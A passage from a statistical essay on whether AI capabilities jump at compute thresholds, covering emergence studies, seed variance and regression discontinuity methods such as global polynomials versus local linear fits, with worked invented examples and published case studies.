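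Scores that stay near chance and then climb gradually form a kink rather than a jump. The evidence for this kink also comes from few models. The 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks, so the rise appears only in successive checkpoints from three longer training runs. Du and colleagues did not try continuous scoring on the mathematics problems.

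A threshold in loss does not correspond to a single threshold in compute either, because the loss also depends on how the developer divides the compute between model size and data. The value 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer.

### Five models or seventy-seven

Too few models can produce an apparent jump even with a good metric. Suppose scores follow a logistic curve in log compute that rises from 5% at 10^24 FLOP to 95% at 10^25. Five models trained at tenfold steps in compute from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP would score about 0%, 0%, 0%, 5% and 95%. Three more models, evenly spaced on a log scale between the last two, would score 19%, 50% and 81%, and the rise would look gradual.

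Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, argued that the early charts included too few models. They gathered 77 public models from 21 families and re-examined four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With more models on the chart, the scores followed smooth sigmoids. Curves fitted only to weaker models predicted the stronger ones well, and the researchers' published forecasts also held for models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

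However, the horizontal axis of these charts shows the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match each model's results on other benchmarks, rather than the model's own training compute. Ruan and colleagues calculated this figure from a summary of those results. Raw compute gave much worse predictions, probably because some model families get more out of the same compute than others. If all abilities jumped together at some level of training compute, the points would move right as well as up, and the curve could still look smooth.

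Ruan and colleagues report that, within a model family, their main capability measure rises almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). Their results are good evidence that the four tasks improve in step with general ability. They are weaker evidence that general ability never jumps with compute, because most families have only a few sizes.

### Different outcomes from the same recipe

These charts usually show one training run at each size. A repeat run with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, might turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, models trained with different seeds fall into two clusters, those that have learned the skill and those that have not.

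An invented example shows how this produces jumps. At four successive model sizes, the chance that a training run succeeds is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Successful runs score 90% and failed ones score 5%. The average score rises by 17 points at each step, from 22% to 73%. But a researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing the score jump once from 5% to 90% and stay there, and the size at which it jumps is random.

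Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually. By choosing among the seeds, the researchers could produce either an abrupt curve or a nearly straight one from the same training recipe.

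To check whether exact match had caused the clusters, they used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the clusters remained. Continuous scoring therefore does not remove every apparent jump, although Schaeffer and colleagues' account might suggest that it would. The results are also evidence against treating the model size at which one run succeeds as the size the skill requires.

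One change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No addition model succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a cluster of highly successful runs appeared at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (the units that let a transformer relate one token to another). Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed until the models were larger, so a chart with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high. Because layers come in whole numbers, a sudden change between two and three layers does not establish a break on a continuous compute axis.

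On the counting task, the average score fell over part of the range of model widths. Fewer runs succeeded in that part of the range as width increased, but the scores of the successful runs kept rising.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with two existing models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, its runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%.

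Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that the model failed to answer in the required format. Much of this split therefore reflects whether a model relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, not how much it knew. The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001), but they did not appear in the ordinary training loss. Nobody has shown the same pattern across full training runs of frontier models, which developers rarely repeat.

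### Abrupt changes within one run

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden change in a much smaller model. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 passes through the text. Between passes 230 and 250, several statistics of its output changed together. Around the same time, the average length of its correctly formed words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The loss curves showed nothing unusual.

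This change happened during training, not between models of different sizes. For a model of fixed size, going from 230 to 250 passes takes only about 9% more compute, or 0.04 decades. Hong and Hong argue that their measures avoid the metric problem because they are continuous. But they count a word as correct only if the whole string appears in the source text, so a model that steadily improves at each letter would still produce longer correct words rather suddenly. Their experiment suggests that a developer who watches only the loss could miss a change in behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the learning itself was discontinuous.

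A chart alone cannot show what changed inside the model. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physics sense. They look instead for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability, and they note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested this way.

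### How common discontinuities are

How likely an apparent jump is to be real depends partly on how often real jumps occur. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) put the base rate of discontinuities low and expect threshold effects to be minimal. They think individual tasks may show jumps while general capability rises smoothly.

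They call the resulting assumption approximate continuity. It says that general capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because the inputs could grow very fast if AI systems took over AI research. The assumption matters to their safety plan, which relies on testing each generation of models before a much more capable one arrives. A low base rate of jumps supports that plan but does not show whether capabilities jump at any particular threshold.

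Suppose, for illustration, that one threshold in 20 has a real jump, and that an analyst's test detects 80% of real jumps and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other thresholds. A positive result is then correct about 46% of the time. If all-or-nothing marking and sparse data raise the false-alarm rate to 30%, the share of positive results that are correct drops to about 12%.

### Choices to make before fitting

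An analyst can reduce the risk of a false jump by choosing the metric and the number of test questions before looking at the results. The metric should fit the research question. Exact match suits a question about whether models can complete a task, and the probability of the correct answer suits one about gradual learning. Reporting both for the same outputs, with the chance level marked, lets readers see whether a rise depends on the scoring. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a very low score from zero.

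The analyst should choose the task set in advance too. With 200 tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 10 will appear to jump even if none does, and a paper that features only those will look convincing.

The number of seeds limits how precisely the chance of success at a given size can be estimated. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error of that estimate is about 22 percentage points with five seeds and 6 points with 80. If only one run in 10 succeeds, all five runs in a five-seed experiment will fail 59% of the time. Frontier models usually have only one run each, but the analyst can at least describe the result as one draw from an unknown range of outcomes.

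The last choice is the number of models per decade of compute. To fit a straight line to the half-decade on each side of a threshold, an analyst needs at least three models on each side, or six in that decade, because a line through two points fits perfectly and leaves no way to judge the scatter. With fewer models, the analyst can still report the rise between the two nearest models and the gap in compute between them.

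## Why high-order polynomials produce false jumps

Even with well-chosen scores and a reasonable number of models, an analyst can create a false jump by fitting the wrong kind of curve. In a common global method, the analyst fits one polynomial to all the models below the threshold and another to all those above it, then extends both curves to the threshold and takes the difference in their heights there as the jump.

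Raising the degree of a polynomial reduces bias in large samples, but with as few observations as AI forecasters usually have, it can greatly increase the variance of the estimated jump. Researchers have often used cubic or higher-degree polynomials because a flexible curve seems more cautious than a straight line.

### Ten models and four answers

Suppose an analyst has five models on each side of a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 decades. The models above the threshold have invented scores of 52, 55, 57, 61 and 62, from nearest to farthest, and those below have invented scores of 47, 45, 41, 38 and 36, in the same order.

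One straight line through all ten models, rising 13.4 points per decade, passes within a point of every score. Nothing in the data calls for a jump. Separate polynomials on the two sides nevertheless give these estimates:

| Degree | Level just below | Level just above | Estimated jump | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 50.1 | 49.6 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 50.6 | 48.6 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
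| 3 (cubic) | 46.4 | 51.4 | +5.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 (quartic) | 41.0 | 37.0 | −4.0 | 22.4 |

The standard errors assume that each score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. None of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, but an analyst who fitted only the cubic and looked at the chart would see a gain of 5 points at the threshold. The two nearest models are 0.4 decades of compute apart, and the straight line through all ten models rises 5.4 points over that distance, so their scores of 47 and 52 do not confirm a jump, although they might seem to.

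The quartic passes exactly through all five scores on each side but gives the least believable answer. It puts the level just above the threshold at 37, although a model only 0.2 decades away scores 52. Below the threshold, the curve falls from 47 at the nearest model to 41 at the threshold. Because the quartic leaves no residuals, regression software cannot estimate the noise. The figure of 22.4 is available only because the example fixes the noise in advance.

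### How a polynomial weights the scores

The fitted height at the threshold is a weighted sum of all the scores on that side. If model $i$ has score $Y_i$ and lies at distance $d_i$ from the threshold, a least-squares polynomial of degree $K$ gives

$$\hat\mu = \sum_i w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbf{e}_1^\top\Big(\sum_j \mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i = (1, d_i, d_i^2, \dots, d_i^K)^\top.$$

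Both sums run over the models on one side. The vector $\mathbf{e}_1$, with a 1 in first place and zeros elsewhere, picks out the polynomial's constant term, which is its height at distance zero. The weights $w_i$ depend only on the models' compute and the polynomial's degree, so an analyst can calculate them before seeing any scores.

In the ten-model example, the weights are the same on both sides:

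| Distance from threshold (decades) | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 2.2 | −5 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |

The weights are large and alternate in sign because a fit of degree $K$ must exactly reproduce any scores that lie on a polynomial of that degree. The weights must therefore sum to 1 and satisfy $\sum_i w_i d_i^k = 0$ for every power $k$ from 1 to $K$. Since all the distances are positive, these sums can be zero only if some weights are negative. Each extra degree adds another condition. At degree 4 there are five conditions for five weights, and the only solution is 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1.

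These weights multiply any error in the scores. If the second-nearest model above the threshold had scored 54 instead of 55, the quartic's jump would be +6 instead of −4. If it had scored 56, the jump would be −14.

The standard error of the jump is the noise per score times the square root of the sum of squared weights on both sides. For the quartic, the squares sum to 251 on each side, so the standard error is 22.4 times the noise per score. For the straight line, they sum to 1.1 on each side. With no real jump and normally distributed noise, half of all repetitions of the quartic analysis would show a rise or fall of more than 15 points at the threshold, compared with more than 1 point for the straight line.

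Noise of 1 point is optimistic for AI models. Fine-tuning and other later improvements can matter as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which adds more than 13 points here. With noise of 3 points, the four standard errors would triple to about 4, 9, 21 and 67.

### Why the curve swings at the ends

A fitted polynomial is much more stable in the middle of the data than at its edges, because scores on both sides constrain it. With 1 point of noise, the quartic's value midway between the second and third models has a standard error of 0.9 points. At the threshold, only 0.2 decades beyond the nearest model, the standard error is 15.8 points. A jump estimate compares two fitted curves at the threshold, where both are least reliable.

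Polynomials can also swing at the ends even when the data contain no noise, which is called Runge's phenomenon. The standard example is the smooth, bell-shaped curve $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1. A polynomial of degree 10 can pass exactly through 11 equally spaced points on this curve, but at $x = 0.94$, between the last two points, the polynomial's height is 1.96 and the curve's is 0.04. Adding more equally spaced points and raising the degree to match makes the swings larger.

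Sebastian Calonico, Matias Cattaneo and Rocío Titiunik, who develop software for regression discontinuity, gave this as the main reason not to estimate jumps with global polynomials in comments on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2018). Their software plots such curves, but they intended the plots as illustrations. They also warned of the opposite error, in which a global polynomial can smooth over a real discontinuity in the middle of its range.

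Part of the instability comes from fitting two unrelated curves, one on each side of the threshold. In *Update on a regression discontinuity dispute* (2026), Gelman prefers a single curve with a jump added at the threshold. In the ten-model example, two separate cubics give an estimated jump of +5.0 with a standard error of 7.0, while a single cubic with an added jump gives −1.8 with a standard error of 2.4. A single quartic gives the same estimate as the single cubic because the models lie symmetrically around the threshold. The single-curve approach also assumes that the curve has no kink at the threshold, and an analyst looking for a change in AI progress may not want to rule that out.

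### Tests on pupils and earnings

Gelman and Imbens made the best-known case against the method in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2014). They recommended local linear or local quadratic fits, or other smooth functions, and kept that recommendation in the journal version (2019). The figures here are from the 2014 working paper.

One of their examples uses Jordan Matsudaira's data on 68,798 pupils. Those who scored below a threshold in mathematics or reading had to attend a summer programme, and the outcome is a later mathematics score. Gelman and Imbens calculated the weights for the 45,906 pupils above the threshold, scaling them to average 1. The pupil farthest from the threshold, 168 points above it, received these weights:

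| Degree of global polynomial | Farthest pupil's weight | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | −0.167 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −16.3 | 0.112 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 0.077 | 0.013 |
| 5 | −3.7 | 0.069 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.104 | 0.018 |

A pupil so far from the threshold provides almost no information about what happens there, and so should have a weight close to zero. The local linear fit used only pupils within 27.6 points of the threshold, so it gave this pupil a weight of zero. The estimated effect was 0.080 with the local linear fit and 0.063 with the local quadratic.

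The straight line's estimate has the opposite sign to all the others and is about 21 of its own standard errors from zero. It is biased because the relationship is curved, and its standard error is tiny because there are so many pupils. From degree 3 upwards the estimates range from 0.069 to 0.112, which is wide compared with standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018. A second set of data on summer school, with 70,831 pupils, gave similar results. The straight line estimated an effect of 0.024, while the other five polynomials gave between 0.164 and 0.209 and the two local fits gave 0.196 and 0.176. This is fairly mild evidence against high degrees, partly because four or five estimates will usually cover a wider range than two.

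In the stronger test, Gelman and Imbens related the 1978 earnings of 15,992 people to their average earnings in 1974 and 1975. Later earnings rise smoothly with earlier ones, so the data contain no real jump. The researchers then drew 5,000 false thresholds at random from the data, leaving out the extremes, and tested for a jump at each. A test at the 5% level should find a jump at about 5% of these thresholds.

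| Fit | Share of false thresholds with a significant jump | Median standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Global, degree 1 | 49% | 0.29 |
| Global, degree 2 | 34% | 0.45 |
| Global, degree 3 | 21% | 0.61 |
| Global, degree 4 | 14% | 0.77 |
| Global, degree 5 | 11% | 0.93 |
| Global, degree 6 | 11% | 1.09 |
| Local linear | 7% | 0.46 |
| Local quadratic | 7% | 0.67 |

The low-degree global fits produced the most false positives, again because of bias. Raising the degree from 1 to 6 removed much of the bias but nearly quadrupled the standard error. Even at degree 6, the false-positive rate was about twice what it should have been, because the usual standard errors are calculated as if the chosen polynomial were the true curve.

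A larger standard error also makes false positives larger, because an estimate normally has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. With the typical standard errors in the table, a false jump would have to reach about 2.1 units of earnings under the sixth-degree polynomial, but only 0.9 under the local linear fit. A researcher who publishes only significant results will therefore publish larger errors with the polynomial.

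The 5,000 thresholds all come from one dataset and reuse the same people, so the percentages are not general error rates. But they are enough to show that lowering the degree of a global polynomial does not eliminate false jumps.

### Air pollution and the Huai River

China once gave free coal for winter heating to cities north of the Huai River but not to those south of it. In 2013, Chen and colleagues used the river as a threshold to study the effects of the resulting air pollution. They fitted a cubic polynomial in distance from the river, the running variable, and estimated that life expectancy was 5.5 years lower in the north (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2 years). That implied a loss of more than 2.5 billion years of life for the 500 million people living there.

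Gelman and Zelizer (2015), in *Evidence on the deleterious impact of sustained use of polynomial regression*, pointed to a table in the study's supplement. The cubic gave an estimate of 5.5 years (standard error 2.4), but a straight line gave 1.6 years (standard error 1.7), which is not statistically significant. According to a World Bank blog post, the quadratic gave 1.3 years, also not significant, while the fourth- and fifth-degree polynomials gave 5.4 to 5.6 years.

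The curves of degrees 3, 4 and 5 could agree even if the drop isn't real. They use the same data, and each includes the lower-degree curves as special cases, so they can all follow the same accidental pattern near the river. Gelman and Zelizer noted that much of the estimated drop comes from the fitted curve's steep slope near the river. The curve climbs sharply as it approaches the river, and the drop brings it back down.

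Gelman and Zelizer objected to the 5.5-year figure, which newspapers repeated as fact. They did not dispute that air pollution kills people or claim that the straight line was right. Chen and colleagues had reasons in the data for preferring the cubic, but Gelman and Zelizer thought that no polynomial in distance was adequate, because places in China differ in many other ways that affect life expectancy. A decade later, in *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity*, Gelman and Imbens (2025) added that there is no particular reason to expect a consistent relationship between life expectancy and distance north of a river. In a school study, a fitted curve has a plausible basis because test scores strongly predict later test scores.

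### A case with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of the Huai River policy, so Gelman and Zelizer also tested polynomials on an experiment where the effect was known. Researchers had sent mailings to randomly chosen people to encourage them to vote, and a comparison of all recipients with all non-recipients gave an effect of 9.7 percentage points. Green and colleagues had earlier turned this experiment into an artificial regression discontinuity at age 55 by keeping only recipients on one side and only non-recipients on the other. A fourth-degree polynomial recovered roughly the right effect.

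Gelman and Zelizer repeated the exercise with the dividing line at every age from 40 to 70, using cubic and fifth-degree polynomials. The estimates varied widely from one age to the next, especially with the fifth-degree curve, and were badly wrong at ages 43, 46 and 66. Gelman and Zelizer concluded that the good result at 55 was largely luck. For a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, an analyst usually has just one sample of models and no experiment to check against, and so couldn't tell a lucky estimate from an unlucky one.

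A finding estimated with a high-degree polynomial can still be true. Anjali Thomas's 2018 study of public works in North India used a global fourth-degree polynomial and found that national legislators directed more spending to constituencies held by state legislators from their own party. Her 2026 re-analysis, which Gelman discussed in the same blog post as his preference for a single curve, reports that the result holds with lower degrees and with local fits at several bandwidths. Thomas was checking her own study, but refitting the data in these ways is the right kind of check.

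### Sweden's ban on buying sex

The running variable can also be time. Sweden banned the purchase of sex in January 1999. Riccardo Ciacci (2024) used monthly figures for Swedish regions from 1997 to 2014 and estimated that the ban increased rape by 44% to 62%. This was surprising because, as Adema, Folke and Rickne pointed out in *Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* (2025), the number of reported rapes was flat around the time of the reform.

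The original error came from Ciacci's inclusion of a separate adjustment for each year and each month of the year, not from high-order polynomials. The year alone determines whether a month falls before or after the ban, so the regression could not separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the years. The software therefore dropped some of the adjustments arbitrarily, including those for December and January, the months on either side of the threshold.

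The journal appointed a committee of specialists, which reported its findings in Flores-Lagunes (2024), *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci*. The committee found a fundamental error but no misconduct, and judged that the true estimate was probably smaller and less precise than the published one. It recommended replacing the yearly adjustments, which can change abruptly each January, with a low-order polynomial in time fitted near the threshold.

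Ciacci then defended the large estimates in *Re-analysis of Adema et al. (2025a)*, using corrected data, and said they did not result from technical or coding mistakes. His critics replied in Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025), *Still no reform effect, just overfitted control functions and inflated precision*. A control function is the part of the model that accounts for the trend in the running variable, as the polynomials do in the ten-model example. If it follows random variation too closely, it can bend near the threshold and leave a gap that looks like an effect. The critics also said Ciacci had grouped related observations incorrectly when calculating the standard errors, which made the estimates look more precise than they were.

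The critics published a peer-reviewed version of their replication, *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape* (Adema, Folke and Rickne, 2026), in May 2026. The journal has retracted the original article despite Ciacci's objections (Retraction Watch, *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction*, 2026). This case is weaker evidence against polynomials than the Huai River study because it involved several errors. But the large estimates in both studies depended on how the researchers modelled the trend, and a simple plot of reported rapes over time showed no obvious break.

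### How much one distant model matters

Albada (2025), in a comment published under the same title as Gelman and Imbens's paper, challenged their argument about weights. A global polynomial gives extreme weights to observations in parts of the range where there are few of them. Since so few observations receive those weights, Albada argued, they usually contribute little to the estimate. (Albada also found that local fits can produce too many false positives.)

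The objection holds for the pupils. The farthest pupil has a weight of 17.1, on a scale where the weights average 1 across all 45,906 pupils. If that pupil's later score rose by one unit, the estimate would change by 17.1 divided by 45,906, or about 0.0004 units.

It fails in the ten-model example. On the same scale, the quartic gives the farthest model above the threshold a weight of only 5, less than a third of the pupil's. But there are just five models on that side, so a one-point change in that model's score moves the estimated jump by one point. The models nearer the threshold have weights of 25 or 50, so the same change in one of their scores moves the estimate by 5 or 10 points. With so few observations, extreme weights can distort the estimate even when they don't fall on distant models.

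Suppose an analyst has 21 models above the threshold, with four at each of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 decades of compute above it and one at 1.5 decades. In a straight-line fit, the largest model gets a weight of −0.18, where all the weights sum to 1. If that model scored 10 points higher, the estimated level at the threshold would fall by 1.8 points, even though the model used more than 30 times the threshold compute.

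The largest model's weight is only 0.05 with a quadratic and −0.01 with a cubic, because these curves can bend to reach one isolated model without moving much at the threshold. Albada's point therefore holds for the higher degrees in this sample. But if each score has 1 point of noise, the standard error of the estimated level rises with the degree, from 0.35 points for the line to 0.61 for the quadratic and 1.23 for the cubic. Most of the added error comes from the 20 models near the threshold.

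An analyst can check this for any set of models before looking at the scores, by multiplying each model's weight by a plausible error in its score. If one distant model can move the estimate by as much as the jump in question, the analyst has to justify keeping it. This choice is harder with few models. According to the World Bank post, a small sample may force researchers to use distant observations and accept that the result depends more on the assumed curve.

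## Fitting straight lines near the threshold

A local linear estimator avoids the swings of high-order polynomials by fitting straight lines, and only to models near the threshold. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) points out that a local fit is treated as an approximation, unlike an ordinary regression, which assumes the fitted curve is the true one. The analyst therefore accepts some bias from the start.

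### The estimate step by step

The analyst first chooses a bandwidth $h$ and a kernel, which weights models by their distance from the threshold. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) describes three common kernels. If $u$ is a model's distance from the threshold divided by $h$, the uniform kernel gives every model within the bandwidth a weight of 1, the triangular kernel gives it $1-u$, and the Epanechnikov kernel gives it $1-u^2$. All three give models outside the bandwidth a weight of zero.

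The next step is a weighted least-squares fit on each side. Above the threshold $c$, the analyst finds the height $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i:\,X_i \ge c} K\!\left(\frac{|X_i-c|}{h}\right)\big(Y_i-\alpha-\beta(X_i-c)\big)^2,$$

where $K$ is the kernel and $\alpha$ is the height of the line at the threshold. The same calculation for the models below gives a second line. The estimated jump is the difference between the two heights, $\hat\tau = \hat\alpha_+ - \hat\alpha_-$.

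As with a polynomial, each height is a weighted sum of the scores on its side. For a model at distance $d_i$ with kernel weight $K_i$, the weight in that sum is

$$w_i = \frac{K_i\,(S_2 - S_1 d_i)}{S_0 S_2 - S_1^2}, \qquad S_k = \sum_j K_j d_j^k.$$

With a triangular kernel reaching 1.2 decades, the ten invented models from the last section get these weights:

| Distance (decades) | Score below | Score above | Kernel weight | Weight in the estimate |
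|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47 | 52 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 41 | 57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 61 | 0.33 | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 62 | 0.17 | −0.2 |

The two farthest models have negative weights because raising a distant score tilts the line so that it meets the threshold at a lower score. The level just above the threshold is 52 + 0.4 × 55 − 0.2 × 61 − 0.2 × 62 = 49.4, and the level just below is 50.2. The estimated jump is −0.8, with a standard error of 1.6 if each score contains 1 point of noise.

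The local lines rise by 14.7 points per decade below the threshold and 13.4 above it. Like the single line in the previous section, they account for the whole 5-point gap between the two nearest models.

The choice of kernel makes little difference here. An Epanechnikov kernel of the same width also gives −0.8. A uniform kernel gives −0.5, the same as the global straight lines in the last section, because all ten models fall inside the window. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend the triangular kernel, which gives the most accurate estimate in large samples when paired with its best bandwidth. Lee and Lemieux (2010), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, prefer the uniform kernel because it amounts to an ordinary regression on the nearby data. An analyst who wants to emphasise the closest observations can narrow the window.

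### Why a line does better than an average

A simpler local method compares the average scores on the two sides. With the same triangular kernel, the averages for the ten models are 55.7 and 43.3, which implies a jump of 12.3 points, all of it due to the slope. In the middle of a dataset, an average works reasonably well because lower scores on one side of a point offset higher scores on the other. At the threshold, each average includes models from only one side, so nothing offsets the slope.

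Narrowing the window reduces the bias of an average only in proportion to the bandwidth $h$. Fitting a straight line removes the bias from the slope and leaves only the bias from curvature, which shrinks in proportion to $h^2$. Halving a narrow bandwidth therefore halves the bias of an average but cuts the bias of a line to about a quarter.

Lee and Lemieux illustrate the difference with 6,558 US elections. They estimate how much winning one election increases a party's share of the vote in the next. The running variable is the party's margin of victory or defeat, and the estimates below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

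| Bandwidth (points of vote margin) | Elections | Averages | Straight lines | Quadratics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,558 | 34.7 (0.3) | 11.8 (0.6) | 5.2 (0.8) |
| 50 | 4,900 | 25.7 (0.4) | 9.0 (0.7) | 8.2 (1.0) |
| 25 | 2,763 | 17.9 (0.4) | 8.2 (0.8) | 6.9 (1.3) |
| 10 | 1,209 | 12.5 (0.6) | 6.1 (1.3) | 5.7 (2.0) |
| 1 | 106 | 8.8 (1.5) | 9.6 (2.8) | 9.8 (4.5) |

The averages approach the other estimates only when the window is very narrow. At a margin of 1 point, the three methods roughly agree and the average has the smallest standard error. Lee and Lemieux suggest averages for very narrow windows, low-order polynomials for moderate ones and higher-order polynomials for very wide ones. That advice relies on having 106 elections within one point of the threshold. A forecaster with five models on each side cannot narrow the window enough for an average to work.

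### Local quadratics

A local quadratic adds a squared term to each line, so the fit can follow a bend inside the window. It also needs larger weights, which in the ten-model example become 2.0, −0.4, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.4. The estimated jump changes only from −0.8 to −1.0, but its standard error doubles from 1.6 to 3.2.

The extra term is more useful when the curve bends sharply, provided the scores aren't too noisy. Suppose the ten models instead follow a smooth logistic curve, with no noise, that rises from 12% one decade below the threshold to 88% one decade above it. The local lines give a false jump of 6.4 points, and the local quadratics give one of −1.5. If each score contains 1 point of noise, the typical error, combining bias and variance, is about 6.6 points for the lines and 3.5 for the quadratics. With 3 points of noise, the lines have the smaller error, at about 8.0 points compared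 with 9.6 for the quadratics.

Pei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Local Polynomial Order in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, turned this trade-off into a method for choosing the order. They found that 76 of 110 regression discontinuity studies in leading economics journals relied mainly on local polynomials, and that 45 of those used straight lines. For a polynomial of order $p$ fitted to $n$ observations, the mean squared error is approximately

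$$h^{2p+2}B_p^2 + \frac{V_p}{nh}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, where $B_p$ depends on the curve. The second is the variance, where $V_p$ depends on the noise and the density of the data. The analyst estimates both terms for each order at its best bandwidth and picks the order with the smallest total.

Higher-order polynomials become more accurate relative to straight lines as the sample grows. With ideal bandwidths, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/5}$ for a line and $n^{-6/7}$ for a quadratic. In a simulation based on the election data, the quadratic became more accurate than the line at about 1,470 observations. In another, based on a study of the American preschool programme Head Start, the quadratic was more accurate at every sample size up to 7,000, and its error was 37% lower at the study's actual size of 3,105.

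The selection method worked less consistently when Pei and colleagues had to estimate the bandwidth from the data. On simulated samples of 6,558 elections, it chose the straight line 87% of the time, even though the quadratic's error was 11% lower, and it did slightly worse than always using a line. In the Head Start simulation, the method cut the error by 44%. With 500 observations, it did worse than a line in the election simulation but better in the Head Start simulation.

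Even 500 observations is far more than most AI forecasters have. With a few dozen models, the curvature estimate that the method needs would probably be mostly noise. A line is the safer default. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) also defaults to a line but accepts quadratics or cubics in some settings. The analyst can fit a local quadratic as a check, and if the two fits disagree widely, that is a reason to distrust both.

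### LOESS and splines

LOESS, or locally weighted regression, repeats a local fit at many points along the axis and joins the results into a curve. Its window usually covers a fixed share of the data, so it widens where models are sparse. Running LOESS through all the models at once will blur a real jump, because the fits near the threshold mix models from both sides. Running it separately on each side gives another local polynomial estimate at the threshold, with a different kernel and window.

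A restricted cubic spline joins several cubic pieces smoothly and is straight beyond the outermost joins. The straight ends prevent the wild swings of a high-order polynomial. If the analyst fits a separate spline on each side of the threshold, each one is straight near the threshold, and the position of the nearest join affects the estimate much as a bandwidth does.

A researcher asked Gelman whether restricted splines, LOESS or related methods would escape his criticism of polynomials. In his reply, *In which we answer some questions about regression discontinuity designs* (2023), Gelman said that he would distrust any estimate that jumps around a lot, and that the convincing analyses he had seen used smooth curves. He did not endorse or reject any of the methods. If a smooth curve doesn't fit, he would narrow the range of data before trying a more flexible curve. A local linear fit follows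 that advice, although Gelman also warns that adjusting only for the running variable can leave out more important differences between the two groups.

### One slope or two

The standard local linear estimator gives each side of the threshold its own slope. Lee and Lemieux argue for this because the jump is the difference between two limits, one from each side. With a shared slope, models above the threshold help determine the limit from below, and vice versa. Lee and Lemieux would report a shared-slope estimate only as a supplement.

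In his August 2026 blog post, Gelman says he would rather fit a single curve with a jump added. This makes some sense for a legal compute threshold. Legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, and developers on both sides of it use similar methods, so it would be odd if the curves on either side had nothing in common.

Shared and separate slopes give the same jump and the same standard error for the ten models, because the models lie symmetrically around the threshold. But new thresholds often have few models above them. With only the nearest two of the five models above the threshold, separate slopes give a jump of −1.2 with a standard error of 2.5, and a shared slope gives −1.1 with a standard error of 1.7.

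This precision depends on the slopes being equal. Suppose those seven models follow the earlier curve with a kink but no jump, gaining 5 points per decade below the threshold and 15 above. Even without noise, fitting a shared slope gives a false jump of 2.2 points, while fitting separate slopes correctly gives zero. An analyst who suspects that progress speeds up at the threshold should therefore keep the slopes separate and accept the larger standard error.

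As a compromise, Ghosh, Imbens and Wager (2025), in *PLRD*, assume that one smooth curve underlies both sides and that crossing the threshold can add only a jump and a change of slope, so both sides must have the same curvature. The method chooses the weights that best balance noise against the worst bias that a plausible curve could cause. If a preliminary test strongly rejects shared curvature, the method drops that assumption.

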